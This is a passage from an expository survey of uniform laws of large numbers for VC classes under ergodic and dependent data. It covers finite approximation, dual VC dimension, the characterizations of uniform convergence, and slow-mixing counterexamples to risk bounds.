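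*Lecture 18. Glivenko–Cantelli theorem* (Delatte, 2022) gives the argument for independent data, where the law of large numbers gives convergence for the bracket endpoints. The ergodic theorem can replace the law of large numbers because the argument uses only convergence for each of finitely many sets.

Kwapień (2012), in *On a property of VC classes*, turned this observation into a general theorem. Let λ be a fixed probability distribution, and let ν₁, ν₂, … be any random probability distributions such that, for each measurable set A, νₙ(A) converges to λ(A) with probability one. Then the convergence is uniform over every countable class of finite VC dimension. The distributions νₙ need not come from a stationary process. For example, suppose the odd-numbered observations are independent draws from one distribution and the even-numbered ones are independent draws from another. The frequency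 of each set converges to the average of its two probabilities, so by Kwapień's theorem the frequencies converge uniformly over every such class. Van Handel's equivalences for the existence of finite brackets include a similar statement.

Other limit theorems can replace the ergodic theorem. *Set-indexed and multiple sums in high dimensions* (2026) combines the finite brackets from Adams and Nobel with a weak law of large numbers, in which the gap is small with high probability at each large sample size.

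Finite approximation also makes mixing uniform. Adams and Nobel (2010), in *Uniform Approximation and Bracketing Properties of VC classes*, consider a process that is mixing in the sense of ergodic theory and a countable class of finite VC dimension. They approximate the sets in the class by unions of cells, so that only finitely many pairs of cells matter, and conclude that

P(X₁ ∈ A and Xₙ ∈ B) − P(A) · P(B) → 0

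uniformly over all A and B in the class. In the earlier example, where each day's value encodes all the coin tosses so far, the coefficient α(a) stays at 1/4 because it allows arbitrarily complicated events. For intervals the dependence fades quickly. The binary digits of a later value begin with the a newest tosses, which are independent of the earlier value, and these digits fix the later value to within 2⁻ᵃ. The difference between the joint probability and the product is therefore at most 2⁻ᵃ for every pair of intervals.

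### Dual VC dimension

It remains to prove that finite VC dimension implies finite approximability. The proof uses a related quantity, the dual VC dimension, to show that a class that is not finitely approximable must have infinite VC dimension.

A class of sets can be written as a table with a row for each set and a column for each point of the space, with a 1 where the set contains the point and a 0 elsewhere. The class shatters a group of points if the rows show every pattern of 0s and 1s in those columns. Exchanging rows and columns gives dual shattering. *Communication Complexity of Universal Features* (2026) describes this as fixing the functions and varying the input, whereas ordinary shattering fixes the inputs and varies the function.

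The *dual VC dimension* is the largest number L of sets in the class whose Venn diagram has all 2ᴸ regions nonempty. For intervals it is 2. Two overlapping intervals can produce all four regions, but three intervals cannot produce all eight, because they have at most six endpoints, which divide the line into at most seven pieces.

A class with infinite dual dimension also has infinite VC dimension. For example, suppose the class contains four sets A₀, A₁, A₂ and A₁₂ whose Venn diagram has all 16 regions. Then some point x₁ lies in only A₁ and A₁₂, and some point x₂ lies in only A₂ and A₁₂. Of these two points, A₀ contains neither, A₁ contains only x₁, A₂ contains only x₂, and A₁₂ contains both, so the class shatters the pair.

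The same construction gives k shattered points from 2ᵏ sets with a full Venn diagram. We label the sets C_U, one for each subset U of {1, …, k}, and choose xᵢ to lie in exactly those C_U for which U contains i. Then C_U contains xᵢ exactly when i is in U. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) presents the argument in terms of the table.

A class of VC dimension d therefore has dual dimension at most 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1, a bound due to Patrick Assouad. According to *Primal and Dual Combinatorial Dimensions* (2021), for every d there are classes of VC dimension d whose dual dimension is 2ᵈ.

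### Building a full Venn diagram

Suppose a class is not finitely approximable. Then there is a number η > 0 such that, for every finite partition, some member of the class has a boundary of probability greater than η. The goal is to find, for every L, members D₁, …, D_L whose Venn diagram has all 2^L regions nonempty. We can assume the class is countable, say A₁, A₂, …, because a class of finite VC dimension has a countable subfamily that comes arbitrarily close in probability to every member.

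A full Venn diagram requires each new member to cut every existing region. Suppose we start with the partition formed by one member and its complement, then repeatedly find a member with a large boundary and refine the partition with it. Each new member cuts cells of total probability greater than η, but the new members may all cut the same region.

Adams and Nobel give an example with disjoint intervals. For instance, let P be uniform on [0, 1] and let the class consist of [0, 1/4), [1/4, 3/8), [3/8, 7/16) and so on, each interval half as long as the one before. The intervals are disjoint, so the VC dimension is 1, as it is for the orbits. Their total length is 1/2, so the first n intervals leave a remainder of probability greater than 1/2, which the next interval splits. So no partition built from finitely many members is a good approximation.

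Adding the cell [1/2, 1] solves the problem. No member cuts this cell, and the part of the remainder below 1/2 has length only 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. Eight cells are enough for ε = 0.01: the first six intervals, the short piece between the sixth interval and 1/2, and [1/2, 1]. The general proof finds extra sets such as [1/2, 1] by taking limits.

**Splitting sets.** For each n, let πₙ be the partition generated by A₁, …, Aₙ, and choose a member whose πₙ-boundary Gₙ has probability greater than η. The regions Gₙ may keep moving as n grows, so they need not converge to a fixed set. Their densities do converge along a subsequence, however. That is, there is a function h with values between 0 and 1 such that, for every measurable set B,

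P(B ∩ Gₙ) → ∫_B h dP

along the subsequence. The function h is a *weak limit* of the indicators of the Gₙ, and it exists because bounded sequences in a Hilbert space have weakly convergent subsequences. For example, if Gₙ consists of alternate intervals of length 2⁻ⁿ, like a striped pattern that becomes finer and finer, then h equals 1/2 everywhere.

Let S₁ be the set where h is positive, which Adams and Nobel call a *splitting set*. S₁ has probability at least η, because h is at most 1 and its integral is at least η. If S₁ ∩ B has positive probability for some set B, then the integral of h over B is positive, so Gₙ ∩ B also has positive probability for all large n in the subsequence. In the example of disjoint intervals, Gₙ is the remainder after n intervals, and S₁ is [1/2, 1], the missing cell.

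The second stage repeats the construction with S₁ included in every partition and produces a splitting set S₂. The third stage includes both S₁ and S₂, and so on. For the disjoint intervals, the construction stops after the first stage, because adding [1/2, 1] to the partitions makes the boundaries small. For a class that is not finitely approximable, every finite partition leaves some boundary larger than η, so the construction never stops.

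Each splitting set has probability at least η, so after N stages a point drawn from P lies, on average, in at least Nη of the sets S₁, …, S_N. If Nη > L, some L + 1 of these sets have an intersection of positive probability. For example, 31 stages are enough when η = 0.1 and L = 3. We keep L + 1 such sets and renumber them S₁, …, S_{L+1} in their original order.

The proof now uses reverse induction, starting from the last splitting set. For L = 2, S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃ has positive probability, so late boundaries from the third stage overlap S₁ ∩ S₂. The partitions in that stage include S₁ and S₂, so each cell lies entirely inside or entirely outside S₁ ∩ S₂. Some member D₂ of the class therefore cuts a cell inside S₁ ∩ S₂, and the parts of S₁ ∩ S₂ inside and outside D₂ both have positive probability.

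D₂ splits S₁ into two parts, one inside D₂ and one outside. Both parts overlap S₂ with positive probability, so late boundaries from the second stage overlap both. A late enough partition in that stage includes D₂ as well as S₁, so each part is a union of cells. A member D₁ with such a boundary therefore cuts a cell inside each part, so all four regions of the Venn diagram of D₁ and D₂ have positive probability.

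For general L, each step uses one splitting set to find a new member that cuts all the existing regions, doubling their number. The steps use the splitting sets in reverse order because a stage's partitions include only the splitting sets from earlier stages. After L steps the Venn diagram has 2ᴸ regions, all of positive probability. Since L can be any number, the dual dimension is infinite, and so is the VC dimension, which completes the proof.

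Van Handel replaces the successive stages with a single limit over all finite partitions. The resulting set is a union of cells in every sufficiently fine partition, so it serves as every splitting set, and the construction can add members one by one without fixing L. Adams and Nobel also used splitting sets in their original proof, but they worked directly with the ergodic process. At each step they chose a sample path on which some member's frequency was far from its probability.

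### Where the proof loses the rate

The Blum–DeHardt step would preserve a rate of convergence if one were available. With N brackets there are at most 2N ends. For independent data, Hoeffding's inequality for each end gives

P(Γₙ > 2ε) ≤ 4N · exp(−2ε²n).

For the sets [0, t) and the uniform distribution, the 100 brackets have only 99 distinct ends other than the empty set and the whole interval. By the same calculation, about 41,400 draws are then enough to make Γₙ at most 0.02 with probability 95%.

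Taking the weak limit loses all information about the speed of convergence. It shows that a suitable partition exists but doesn't bound the number of cells, because it doesn't show how far along the subsequence the required members appear. The number of brackets N is therefore finite but unknown. The proof gives no rate even for independent data, where the 1971 inequality gives an explicit one.

Refining the argument cannot give a general bound on the number of cells. Kwapień cited work by Noga Alon, David Haussler and Emo Welzl showing that, for some classes of VC dimension 2, no bound in terms of ε is possible. Van Handel used their construction to show that the number of brackets can grow arbitrarily fast as ε shrinks. Kwapień said a remaining challenge was to find a more effective proof that could give estimates of the speed of convergence.

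For ergodic data the final step loses the rate again, because the ergodic theorem gives none even for a single bracket end.

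## Whether finite VC dimension is necessary

A countable class of finite VC dimension converges uniformly for every ergodic process. Finite VC dimension is necessary only for the strongest kind of convergence, in which a single rate holds for all distributions. It is not necessary for convergence under every distribution at a speed that may depend on the distribution, or for the weakest kind, which concerns only one fixed distribution of a single observation. Theorems about all three are called "characterizations".

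### One rate for all distributions

A class converges at a common rate if, for every ε, the chance that Γₙ exceeds ε after n independent draws tends to zero uniformly over all distributions. By the theorem for independent data, such a class must have finite VC dimension. If the class shattered sets of every size, then for any n it would shatter some set of 100n points. When n points are drawn uniformly from that set, some member of the class contains the sampled points and no others in the set. That member has sample frequency 1 but probability at most 0.01, so Γₙ is at least 0.99.

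Conversely, the 1971 inequality gives a common rate for every class of finite VC dimension that meets its measurability condition. *Uniform Glivenko–Cantelli Classes* (Caramanis, 2000) shows that uniform convergence can fail without that condition. Its example uses an uncountable set, ordered so that each point has only countably many points below it, and a distribution that gives every countable set probability zero. The class consists of the initial segments {y : y ≤ x}, which are nested, so its VC dimension is 1. But the segment that ends at the largest sampled point contains the whole sample and has probability zero, so Γₙ = 1 for every n.

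A common rate could also mean, more strongly, that the probability of Γ exceeding ε at any time from n onward tends to zero uniformly over distributions. Caramanis listed as an open question whether the two meanings are equivalent for classes without measurability conditions. Crowe (2023) proved in *Equivalence of Weak and Strong Uniform Glivenko-Cantelli Classes* that they always are.

For bounded classes of functions, the fat-shattering dimension takes the place of the VC dimension, and a common rate exists exactly when it is finite at every scale. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, determined what a finite dimension d at a single scale γ guarantees. In their definition, each shattered point may have its own level, and the functions must pass at least γ/2 above or below it. For functions with values between −1 and 1, a sample of order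 (d + log(1/δ))/ε², the same order as for sets, brings all sample averages within γ + ε of their expectations with probability 1 − δ.

Finite VC dimension is no longer necessary if the rate only has to hold for a restricted family of distributions. The convex sets in the plane have infinite VC dimension, because they shatter any finite set of points on a circle. No single rate holds for them over all distributions. If points are drawn independently from the uniform distribution on a circle, the polygon with those points as corners contains the whole sample but has probability 0. Holzman, Moran and Shlimovich (2026), in *Uniform Laws of Large Numbers in Product Spaces*, considered only distributions that are compatible with the division of the space into coordinates, which excludes the uniform distribution on a circle. Uniform convergence then holds exactly when the *linear* VC dimension,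 which counts only shattered sets whose points lie on a line parallel to an axis, is finite. A convex set meets such a line in an interval, so the linear VC dimension of the convex sets is 2.

### Every distribution at its own speed

The finite subsets of the natural numbers also have infinite VC dimension, since they shatter every finite set of numbers. Yet their frequencies converge uniformly for every distribution P on the natural numbers. Given ε, choose M so that the numbers above M have total probability less than ε. For any set A of natural numbers,

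|Pₙ(A) − P(A)| ≤ |Pₙ({1}) − P({1})| + … + |Pₙ({M}) − P({M})| + r,

where r is the larger of the frequency and the probability of the numbers above M. The right-hand side does not depend on A and involves only M + 1 sets. By the ergodic theorem, their frequencies converge to their probabilities, so Γₙ is eventually below 2ε. Caramanis gives a version of this argument for independent draws, but it works for every ergodic process.

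The speed at which frequencies converge to probabilities depends on P. If P is uniform on the first million numbers, then after 10,000 observations the set of sampled numbers has frequency 1 and probability at most 0.01. If P is uniform on the first billion, the gap between frequency and probability is still at least 0.99 after 10 million observations.

Van Handel characterized the classes that converge for every distribution. The theorem assumes that the functions in the class are uniformly bounded and that the space is *standard*, meaning that its measurable sets have the same structure as the Borel sets of a complete separable metric space. It also assumes a weak form of separability. For a class of sets, this requires a countable subfamily such that, for any member A and any finite number of points, some set in the subfamily agrees with A at all of those points. Under these assumptions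 the following statements are equivalent:

- for independent draws from any distribution, Γₙ → 0 with probability one;
- for every distribution and every ε > 0, finitely many brackets of size ε enclose the class;
- for every distribution and every ε > 0, finitely many functions suffice to approximate every member with an expected absolute error of at most ε;
- the class contains no Boolean σ-independent sequence;
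- for every stationary process, the sample averages converge uniformly to their limits along the path.

A sequence of sets A₁, A₂, … is *Boolean σ-independent* if, for every set F of indices, some point lies inside Aⱼ for all j in F and outside Aⱼ for all other j. For example, this holds when Aⱼ is the set of infinite binary sequences whose j-th digit is 1. For functions f₁, f₂, …, the definition fixes two levels α < β and replaces "inside Aⱼ" with fⱼ < α and "outside Aⱼ" with fⱼ > β.

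Such a sequence prevents uniform convergence for some independent source. Suppose we toss a fair coin for each j and choose a point whose memberships match the outcomes. Under the resulting distribution, the sets Aⱼ are independent events of probability 1/2. If we draw n points independently from this distribution, each Aⱼ contains all of them with probability 2⁻ⁿ, independently of the other sets. Since there are infinitely many sets, some Aⱼ almost surely contains the whole sample, so Γₙ is at least 1/2 for every n. The theorem assumes a standard space partly because the chosen point must be a measurable function of the coin tosses.

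The converse extends the proof for classes of finite VC dimension. If no finite collection of small brackets encloses the class under some distribution, repeated splitting produces a sequence of sets in which every finite Venn diagram is full. To obtain every infinite pattern of membership, van Handel chooses a compact set inside each region at every stage. Nested nonempty compact sets have a point in common, and that point has the required pattern.

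Full finite diagrams alone are not enough. Let the points be the binary sequences with only finitely many 1s, and let Aⱼ again be the set of sequences whose j-th digit is 1. Every finite Venn diagram of these sets is full, so the class has infinite VC dimension, but no point lies in all the sets. There are only countably many of these sequences, so by the argument for the natural numbers the class converges for every distribution.

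A Boolean σ-independent sequence needs a different point for each set of indices. There are uncountably many sets of indices, so no class on a countable space contains such a sequence. The class of finite subsets of the natural numbers does not even contain an infinite sequence whose finite Venn diagrams are all full. If the first set has m points, it meets at most m regions of any diagram, but a full diagram of k sets has 2ᵏ⁻¹ regions inside the first set, which is more than m when k is large.

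That argument also applies to the class of finite subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, but convergence fails for this class under the uniform distribution, because the set of sampled points belongs to it. Van Handel uses this example to show why the theorem needs separability. The class is not separable, because the sets in any countable subfamily together cover only countably many points of the interval. The class of orbits of the rotating circle is not separable either.

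The assumption of a standard space also matters. If every subset of the interval counts as measurable and the continuum hypothesis holds, every probability distribution is concentrated on countably many points. Every uniformly bounded class then converges, including those with Boolean σ-independent sequences.

*Learning rates.* The distinction between common and individual rates also applies to learning. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, studied how fast the excess risk, the expected marginal risk of the learned rule minus the lowest marginal risk in the class, tends to zero for independent data. If the same rate must hold for all distributions, the best possible order is n^(−1/2) for a class of finite VC dimension, and no rate exists otherwise. If the constants may depend on the distribution, every class has a learner whose excess risk tends to zero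 under every distribution, though the learner may return rules outside the class. Depending on the class, the optimal speed is then exponential, slightly slower than exponential, slightly faster than n^(−1/2), or arbitrarily slow.

The VC dimension alone does not determine which of these speeds a class has. Suppose the natural numbers are divided into blocks of 1, 2, 3, … numbers, and the rules are all subsets of single blocks. This class shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite, but by Hanneke and Moran's criteria its rate is just short of exponential. The class of all finite subsets of the natural numbers also has infinite VC dimension, but its rate is arbitrarily slow.

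### One fixed distribution

For independent draws from one known distribution P, Vapnik and Chervonenkis gave an exact condition in 1971. Let Sₙ be the number of different labellings that the class produces on the sample X₁, …, Xₙ. Then Γₙ → 0 with probability one exactly when (1/n) log Sₙ → 0 in probability. By Sauer's lemma, a class of finite VC dimension meets this condition for every P. The convex sets in the plane meet it when P is uniform on a disc, but not when P is uniform on a circle, where Sₙ is 2ⁿ. For classes of functions, according to *Uniform Convergence Beyond Glivenko-Cantelli* (2025), Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed in 1981 that the analogous condition is that the number of functions needed to approximate the class on the sample grows subexponentially.

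Michel Talagrand later showed, as Adams and Nobel report, that if no single point has positive probability, convergence fails exactly when there is a set B of positive probability such that the class almost surely shatters all the sampled points that fall in B. In the example of convex sets and the circle, B is the whole circle.

For a fixed class and any ergodic process, one can show that Γₙ converges with probability one to a constant, using the method of *Empirical Discrepancies and Subadditive Processes* (Steele, 1978). The quantity nΓₙ is the largest difference, over the sets in the class, between the number of visits to a set and the expected number. For a record of m + n steps, the difference for each set is the sum of its differences over the first m steps and the last n. The largest difference over the whole record is therefore at most the sum of the largest differences over the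 two parts. Kingman's subadditive ergodic theorem then implies that Γₙ converges to the same constant, either zero or positive, on almost every path. The same reasoning applies to log Sₙ, because each labelling of the record combines a labelling of the first part with one of the second.

For stationary ergodic processes, however, the condition on Sₙ does not determine whether the constant is zero. *A counterexample concerning uniform ergodic theorems for a class of functions* (Nobel, 1995) shows that the characterizations of Vapnik and Chervonenkis and of Talagrand both fail for these processes. *A counterexample concerning the extension of uniform strong laws to ergodic processes* (Adams and Nobel, 2013) constructs a class of sets for which uniform convergence holds for independent draws but fails for some ergodic process whose single observations have the same distribution.

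The rotating circle gives a simple class of this kind. For each k, divide the circle into k² equal arcs. For each arc J, the class contains the union of J and its next k − 1 rotations. This set has probability at most k · (1/k²) = 1/k. The path always starts in one of the arcs, and the set built from that arc contains the path's first k positions. So Γₖ is at least 1 − 1/k for every k, and it tends to 1.

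For independent uniform draws, sample frequencies converge uniformly over the same class, because it has too few sets for one to fit the sample by chance. When k > e/ε, the chance that a set of probability at most 1/k contains at least εn of n independent points is at most (e/(εk))^(εn), and there are only k² sets for each k. With ε = 0.1, the chance that any set with k > 100 contains a tenth or more of 200 draws is below one in a million, and it falls exponentially with the number of draws. The law of large numbers covers the finitely many sets with k ≤ 100. The same argument works for every smaller ε, with a larger cutoff for k.

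The condition on Sₙ holds for this class even along the rotating path. A point that rotates by √2 − 1 takes more than k²/3 steps to return to an arc of length 1/k². So once k exceeds a certain multiple of √n, the path enters J at most once in the relevant n + k steps, and the set built from J picks out either a run of consecutive positions or none. A record of n positions has n(n + 1)/2 such runs. Smaller values of k add at most on the order of n^(3/2) sets. Sₙ therefore grows no faster than a multiple of n², so (1/n) log Sₙ → 0, while Γₙ → 1.

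This is consistent with van Handel's theorem. Because the class is countable and fails for one stationary process, the theorem implies that it also fails for independent draws from some distribution other than the uniform one.

By the Blum–DeHardt argument, frequencies still converge uniformly over a class of sets when the data are dependent but ergodic, provided that for every ε > 0 finitely many brackets of size ε under P cover the class. Adams and Nobel note that the convex sets meet this condition whenever P has a density. The convex sets in the plane have infinite VC dimension, yet the fraction of time an ergodic path spends in each one converges uniformly over all of them if the path's positions have a density.

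Peskir and Weber gave a necessary and sufficient condition for a single ergodic process. For every ε, the class must split into finitely many groups, each with a block length n for which the expected largest difference between two members' n-step averages is below ε. With n = 1 this is essentially the bracket condition. Larger n allows for cancellation over time, but the condition then depends on the process as well as on the class and P.

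### Mean convergence and entropy

Adams and Nobel found an exact condition for one distribution and all ergodic processes at once, but for a weaker kind of convergence. Γₙ is the largest gap on the path that occurs, so different paths may have different worst sets. *Uniform mean convergence* fixes the set before averaging over paths, and requires the expected gap E|Pₙ(A) − P(A)| to tend to zero uniformly over all sets A in the class. For independent draws, the expected gap is at most 1/(2√n) for any set, so every class satisfies the requirement, and only strong dependence can make it fail.

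The condition uses *entropy*. A partition into cells with probabilities p₁, …, pₘ has entropy −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₘ log₂ pₘ). For a sequence of sets from the class, let Hₙ be the entropy of the partition formed by the Venn diagram of the first n sets. The entropy of the class is the supremum of the lower limit of Hₙ/n over all such sequences. Adams and Nobel proved that the entropy of a class under P is zero if and only if uniform mean convergence holds for every ergodic process in which each observation is mapped to the next by a fixed map that preserves P.

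One direction is an approximation argument. If the entropy is zero, then for every δ > 0 there are finitely many sets such that each member of the class differs from one of them only on a set of probability at most δ. Replacing a member by its approximation changes the expected gap by at most 2δ, and the expected gap over the finitely many approximations tends to zero by the ergodic theorem. Every class of finite VC dimension has zero entropy under every distribution, because the number of regions in the Venn diagram of n of its sets is at most a power of n, and Hₙ is at most the logarithm of that number.

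A binary counter shows how positive entropy can cause failure. The counter has infinitely many digits, which start as independent fair coin tosses, and it advances by one at each step, carrying to later digits. The resulting process is stationary and ergodic. Let Aⱼ be the event that the j-th digit is 1. The Venn diagram of the first n sets has 2ⁿ equally likely regions, so Hₙ = n and the entropy of the class is 1. The j-th digit changes only once every 2ʲ⁻¹ steps. Over 100 steps, the 21st digit stays the same with probability above 99.99%, and its frequency is then 0 or 1. For every n, some digit changes so rarely that the expected gap between its frequency and its probability of 1/2 is nearly 1/2.

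The same class can converge in the mean for another process with the same distribution. In the earlier example, where each day's value encodes all the coin tosses so far, the j-th digits over n days are n successive tosses, so the expected gap is at most 1/(2√n) for every j.

Uniform mean convergence nevertheless typically fails when the entropy is positive. Given any invertible ergodic map that preserves P, rearranging the space by another map that preserves P gives a process with the same pattern of dependence over time. Adams and Nobel proved that uniform mean convergence fails for most such rearrangements, in the topological sense that the rearrangements for which it fails include a countable intersection of dense open sets. This is true even of Bernoulli maps, which have the same structure as a sequence of independent draws.

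The theorem does not extend to convergence with probability one. A remark in the 2014 preprint restates the theorem, replacing mean convergence with Γₙ → 0 with probability one for every stationary ergodic process with distribution P. The following family of sets is a counterexample to that version. Let P be the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. For each k, divide the interval into k² equal subintervals and include every union of k of them in the family.

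Each of these unions has probability 1/k, and there are finitely many for each k. So for any δ > 0, all but finitely many sets in the family have probability below δ, and by Adams and Nobel's criterion the family has entropy zero. Mean convergence can be checked directly, because the expected gap of a union with probability 1/k is at most 2/k and the ergodic theorem covers the finitely many sets with small k.

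Any k sample points lie in at most k of the k² subintervals, so some union of k subintervals, with probability 1/k, contains them all. After n observations, taking k = n gives Γₙ ≥ 1 − 1/n. The gap Γₙ therefore tends to 1 for every process with this marginal distribution, including independent draws.

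## Why ergodicity alone gives no risk bound

A risk bound gives a number of examples n that is enough for the learned rule's marginal risk to be within ε of the lowest in the class with probability at least 1 − δ. For independent data, a finite VC dimension gives one such bound for all distributions, but no such bound holds for all ergodic processes, even when the class has only two rules.

### A chain that rarely moves

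Suppose the labels follow a two-state chain that, at each step, moves from 0 to 1 with probability 2q and from 1 to 0 with probability q. The input is the same at every step, so it carries no information. In the long run the chain crosses in each direction equally often, so 2q times the share of time at 0 equals q times the share of time at 1. Label 1 therefore has long-run frequency 2/3. If the chain starts at 1 with probability 2/3, it is a stationary ergodic process.

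The class contains the rules "always 0" and "always 1" and has VC dimension 1. Their marginal risks are 2/3 and 1/3.

Let q = 0.00001 and n = 1,000. The chain starts at 0 with probability 1/3 and then stays there for the next 999 steps with probability (1 − 0.00002)⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.980. So all 1,000 labels are 0 with probability about 0.327. ERM then returns "always 0", whose marginal risk is 1/3 above the lowest in the class. If the labels were independent with the same long-run frequencies, the chance that at least half of them were 0 would be below 10⁻²⁴.

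No other method of learning avoids the problem. In the mirror-image chain, which moves from 1 to 0 with probability 2q and from 0 to 1 with probability q, "always 0" is the better rule, and a record of 1,000 zeros has probability about 0.660. Let u be the probability that a learner returns "always 0" after a record of zeros, and let v be the probability that it returns "always 1" after a record of ones. It returns the worse rule with probability at least

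0.327u + 0.660(1 − v) on the first chain, and 0.660(1 − u) + 0.327v on its mirror image.

The sum of the two has a minimum of 0.654, at u = v = 1, so the learner has excess risk 1/3 with probability at least 0.327 on at least one of the two chains.

More data do not help if q can depend on n. With q = 0.01/n, a chain that starts at 0 stays there for the whole record with probability at least 0.98, so every learner has excess risk 1/3 with probability at least 0.32 on one of the two chains. This holds for every n, so no sample size guarantees excess risk below 1/3 with 70% confidence on all ergodic processes.

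ERM eventually succeeds on each individual chain. For q = 0.00001, Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance to bound the probability of a large deviation, shows that 11 million labels are enough for ERM to return "always 1" with probability 95%. The number of labels given by this bound is proportional to 1/q, and the learner does not know q.

Computing the bound from the observed labels does not help. Suppose a procedure reads n labels and reports an upper limit on the marginal risk of "always 0" that is correct with probability at least 95% for every ergodic process. For any s above 0.05, some slow chain has label 0 with long-run frequency s and produces n zeros in a row with probability above 0.05. After seeing n zeros, the procedure must therefore report at least 1 − s, which is the risk of "always 0" on that chain. Since s can be as close to 0.05 as desired, the reported limit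 must be at least 0.95, however large n is, even though "always 0" has made no errors.

Both chains are even β-mixing, with β(a) = (4/9)(1 − 3q)ᵃ, so knowing that β(a) tends to zero is not enough to give a risk bound. A risk bound also requires an upper bound on β(a) fixed in advance, which excludes chains with very small q.

### Slow convergence for a single set

This failure does not depend on the richness of the class. With probability about 0.987, all 1,000 labels are the same, so the frequency of label 1 is 0 or 1 and differs from its probability by at least 1/3. The 1971 inequality for independent data has a factor m(2n) for the size of the class and a factor exp(−ε²n/8) for the deviation of a single event. A finite VC dimension controls the first factor, but the second fails for the slow chains.

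The argument so far uses a different process for each n, but a single process can also converge slowly at infinitely many n. Let a_n be any sequence of positive numbers that tends to zero, and let p be any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Ryzhikov (2022), in *Slow convergences of the ergodic averages*, proved that there are an ergodic process and a set A with probability p such that, along almost every path and for every constant C, the fraction of the first n steps spent in A differs from p by more than C·a_n for infinitely many n.

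For a set A of probability 1/2, the construction can divide the rest of the space into sets A₁, A₂, A₃, … with probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, and so on. The process passes rarely between A and A₁, much more rarely between A₁ and A₂, and so on. At some time N₁, most paths that started in A or A₁ have not yet left these two sets but have divided their time between them in proportion to their probabilities, so they have spent about 2/3 of their time in A. At a much later time N₂, most paths that started in A, A₁ or A₂ have spent about 4/7 of their time in A, and at N₃ the share is about 8/15. The passages can be so rare, and the times so late, that these deviations from 1/2 are large compared with the given speed of convergence.

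Such slowness need not harm a learner that chooses between only two rules with different risks. On any one ergodic process, ERM always returns the better rule once the sample is large enough, but ergodicity alone does not bound how large that sample must be.

The oldest theorem of this kind, from Krengel's *On the speed of convergence in the ergodic theorem* (1978), covers processes in which an invertible, probability-preserving ergodic map of the interval [0, 1] takes each observation to the next. Given any such map and any rate of convergence, one can choose a continuous function whose averages converge more slowly. Ryzhikov notes that Krengel's theorem also provides a set of probability 1/2 whose frequencies converge that slowly.

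Slow sets exist because every such process can behave like the two-state chain. A *tower* of height h consists of a set B and its next h − 1 images under the map, all pairwise disjoint. A path that enters the tower at B stays inside for h steps. By Rokhlin's lemma, there are towers of every height with any total probability below 1. Take a tower of height 100,000 and total probability 0.1, and let A be the rest of the space, which has probability 0.9. A path that starts in the tower leaves within 1,000 steps only if it starts in the top 1% of the levels, which has probability 0.001. A path that starts outside enters the tower within 1,000 steps with probability at most 0.001. So with probability at least 0.998, the frequency of A over the first 1,000 steps is exactly 0 or 1.

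In *Slow convergence almost everywhere of ergodic averages*, Ryzhikov (2025) slowed the averages at infinitely many times by removing ever taller towers from a set. Suppose the frequency of the remaining set is close to its probability on most paths by time N. Removing another tower, much taller than N and of probability 2a, lowers the set's probability by a fraction of about 2a. Most paths do not meet the new tower in their first N steps, so their frequencies at time N stay the same and are now too high. A path that starts inside the tower is further off, with frequency 0. Since N can be as late as desired, any given rate that tends to zero can be far below a at time N. Ryzhikov also showed that, for most paths, the deviation can stay close to the same positive constant from time N until time N to the power Nᴺ.

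Even the shift that generates independent coin tosses has such sets. They depend on infinitely many tosses, because the frequency of an event about finitely many tosses converges at nearly the rate 1/√n. *The full diapason of convergence rates of Birkhoff averages for ergodic flows* (2026) proves that time averages of an ergodic process in continuous time can converge at speeds ranging from the fastest possible, of order 1/t, to arbitrarily slow, depending on the function averaged.

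### When every set is fast and the class is slow

Even if we knew how fast the frequency of each set in a class converges to its probability, we would not have a rate of uniform convergence over the class. The bracketing proof of uniform convergence needs the frequencies of all the bracket ends to be close to their probabilities, so the rate it gives depends on the number of brackets. Van Handel used finite geometries to prove that a class of VC dimension 2 can need arbitrarily many brackets.

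A *finite projective plane* of prime order r has r² + r + 1 points and the same number of lines. Each line contains r + 1 points, any two points lie on exactly one common line, and any two lines meet in exactly one point. Van Handel divides the natural numbers into consecutive blocks, treats each block as the points of a plane, with orders that increase from block to block, and lets the class consist of all the lines. The class shatters any two points in the same plane, because one line contains both, other lines contain only one or the other, and others contain neither. It shatters no three points, because if a line contains all three, no line contains exactly two of them.

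A count shows how many brackets one plane needs. Let r = 101, so that the plane has 10,303 points and 10,303 lines of 102 points each, and let every point be equally likely. If a bracket encloses two or more lines, its lower end has at most one point. If its size is at most 0.1, its upper end then has at most 1,031 points. Suppose L lines lie within those points, and let d(x) be the number of these lines that pass through x. The sum of the d(x) is 102L, and the sum of their squares is L(L + 101), because each pair of lines shares one point. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

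(102L)² ≤ 1,031 · L(L + 101),

so L is at most 11. Covering 10,303 lines takes at least 937 brackets.

The number of brackets needed for a plane of order r grows in proportion to r. Van Handel gives probability 1/2 to one plane, 1/4 to a second, 1/8 to a third, and so on. Within a plane of probability 2⁻ᵏ, a bracket of size ε for the whole class has size at most 2ᵏε. For every ε below 1/3, some plane has 2ᵏε between 1/3 and 2/3, and that plane alone needs a number of brackets that increases with its order. Because the orders can be as large as desired, for any function of ε, however fast it grows as ε shrinks, some distribution requires more brackets than the function's value at every ε below 1/3.

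This does no harm for independent data, since VC dimension 2 gives a common rate without brackets, but it can do harm for dependent data. For example, in the plane with r = 101, suppose a process draws a random point of its current line at each step and moves to a new random line with probability 0.00001. This process is stationary and ergodic, and every point is equally likely. Over 1,000 steps, the process almost certainly never uses a given line, fixed in advance, as its current line. Every other line meets the fixed line in one point, so about 1 draw in 102 falls on it, which is close to its probability of 102/10,303. With probability above 99.9%, the frequency of the fixed line is within 0.02 of its probability. But with probability 0.99 the path stays on a single line throughout. That line has frequency 1 and probability 0.0099, so the largest gap over the class is about 0.99.

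### Fast convergence without mixing

Some processes that never mix converge faster than independent draws. Suppose a point moves around a circle of circumference 1 by an irrational distance θ at each step, and the class consists of all arcs. The starting point determines every later position, so β(a) does not fall as a grows. The gap Γₙ depends only on θ and n, because changing the starting point rotates the whole sample, and rotating every arc gives the same class.

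How fast the gap shrinks depends on how well fractions approximate θ. Suppose |θ − a/b| < 1/b² for a fraction a/b in lowest terms. Then any b consecutive positions of the path can be matched one-to-one with b evenly spaced points, so that each position is less than 1/b from its point and all are shifted in the same direction. An arc of length ℓ therefore contains between bℓ − 2 and bℓ + 2 of these positions.

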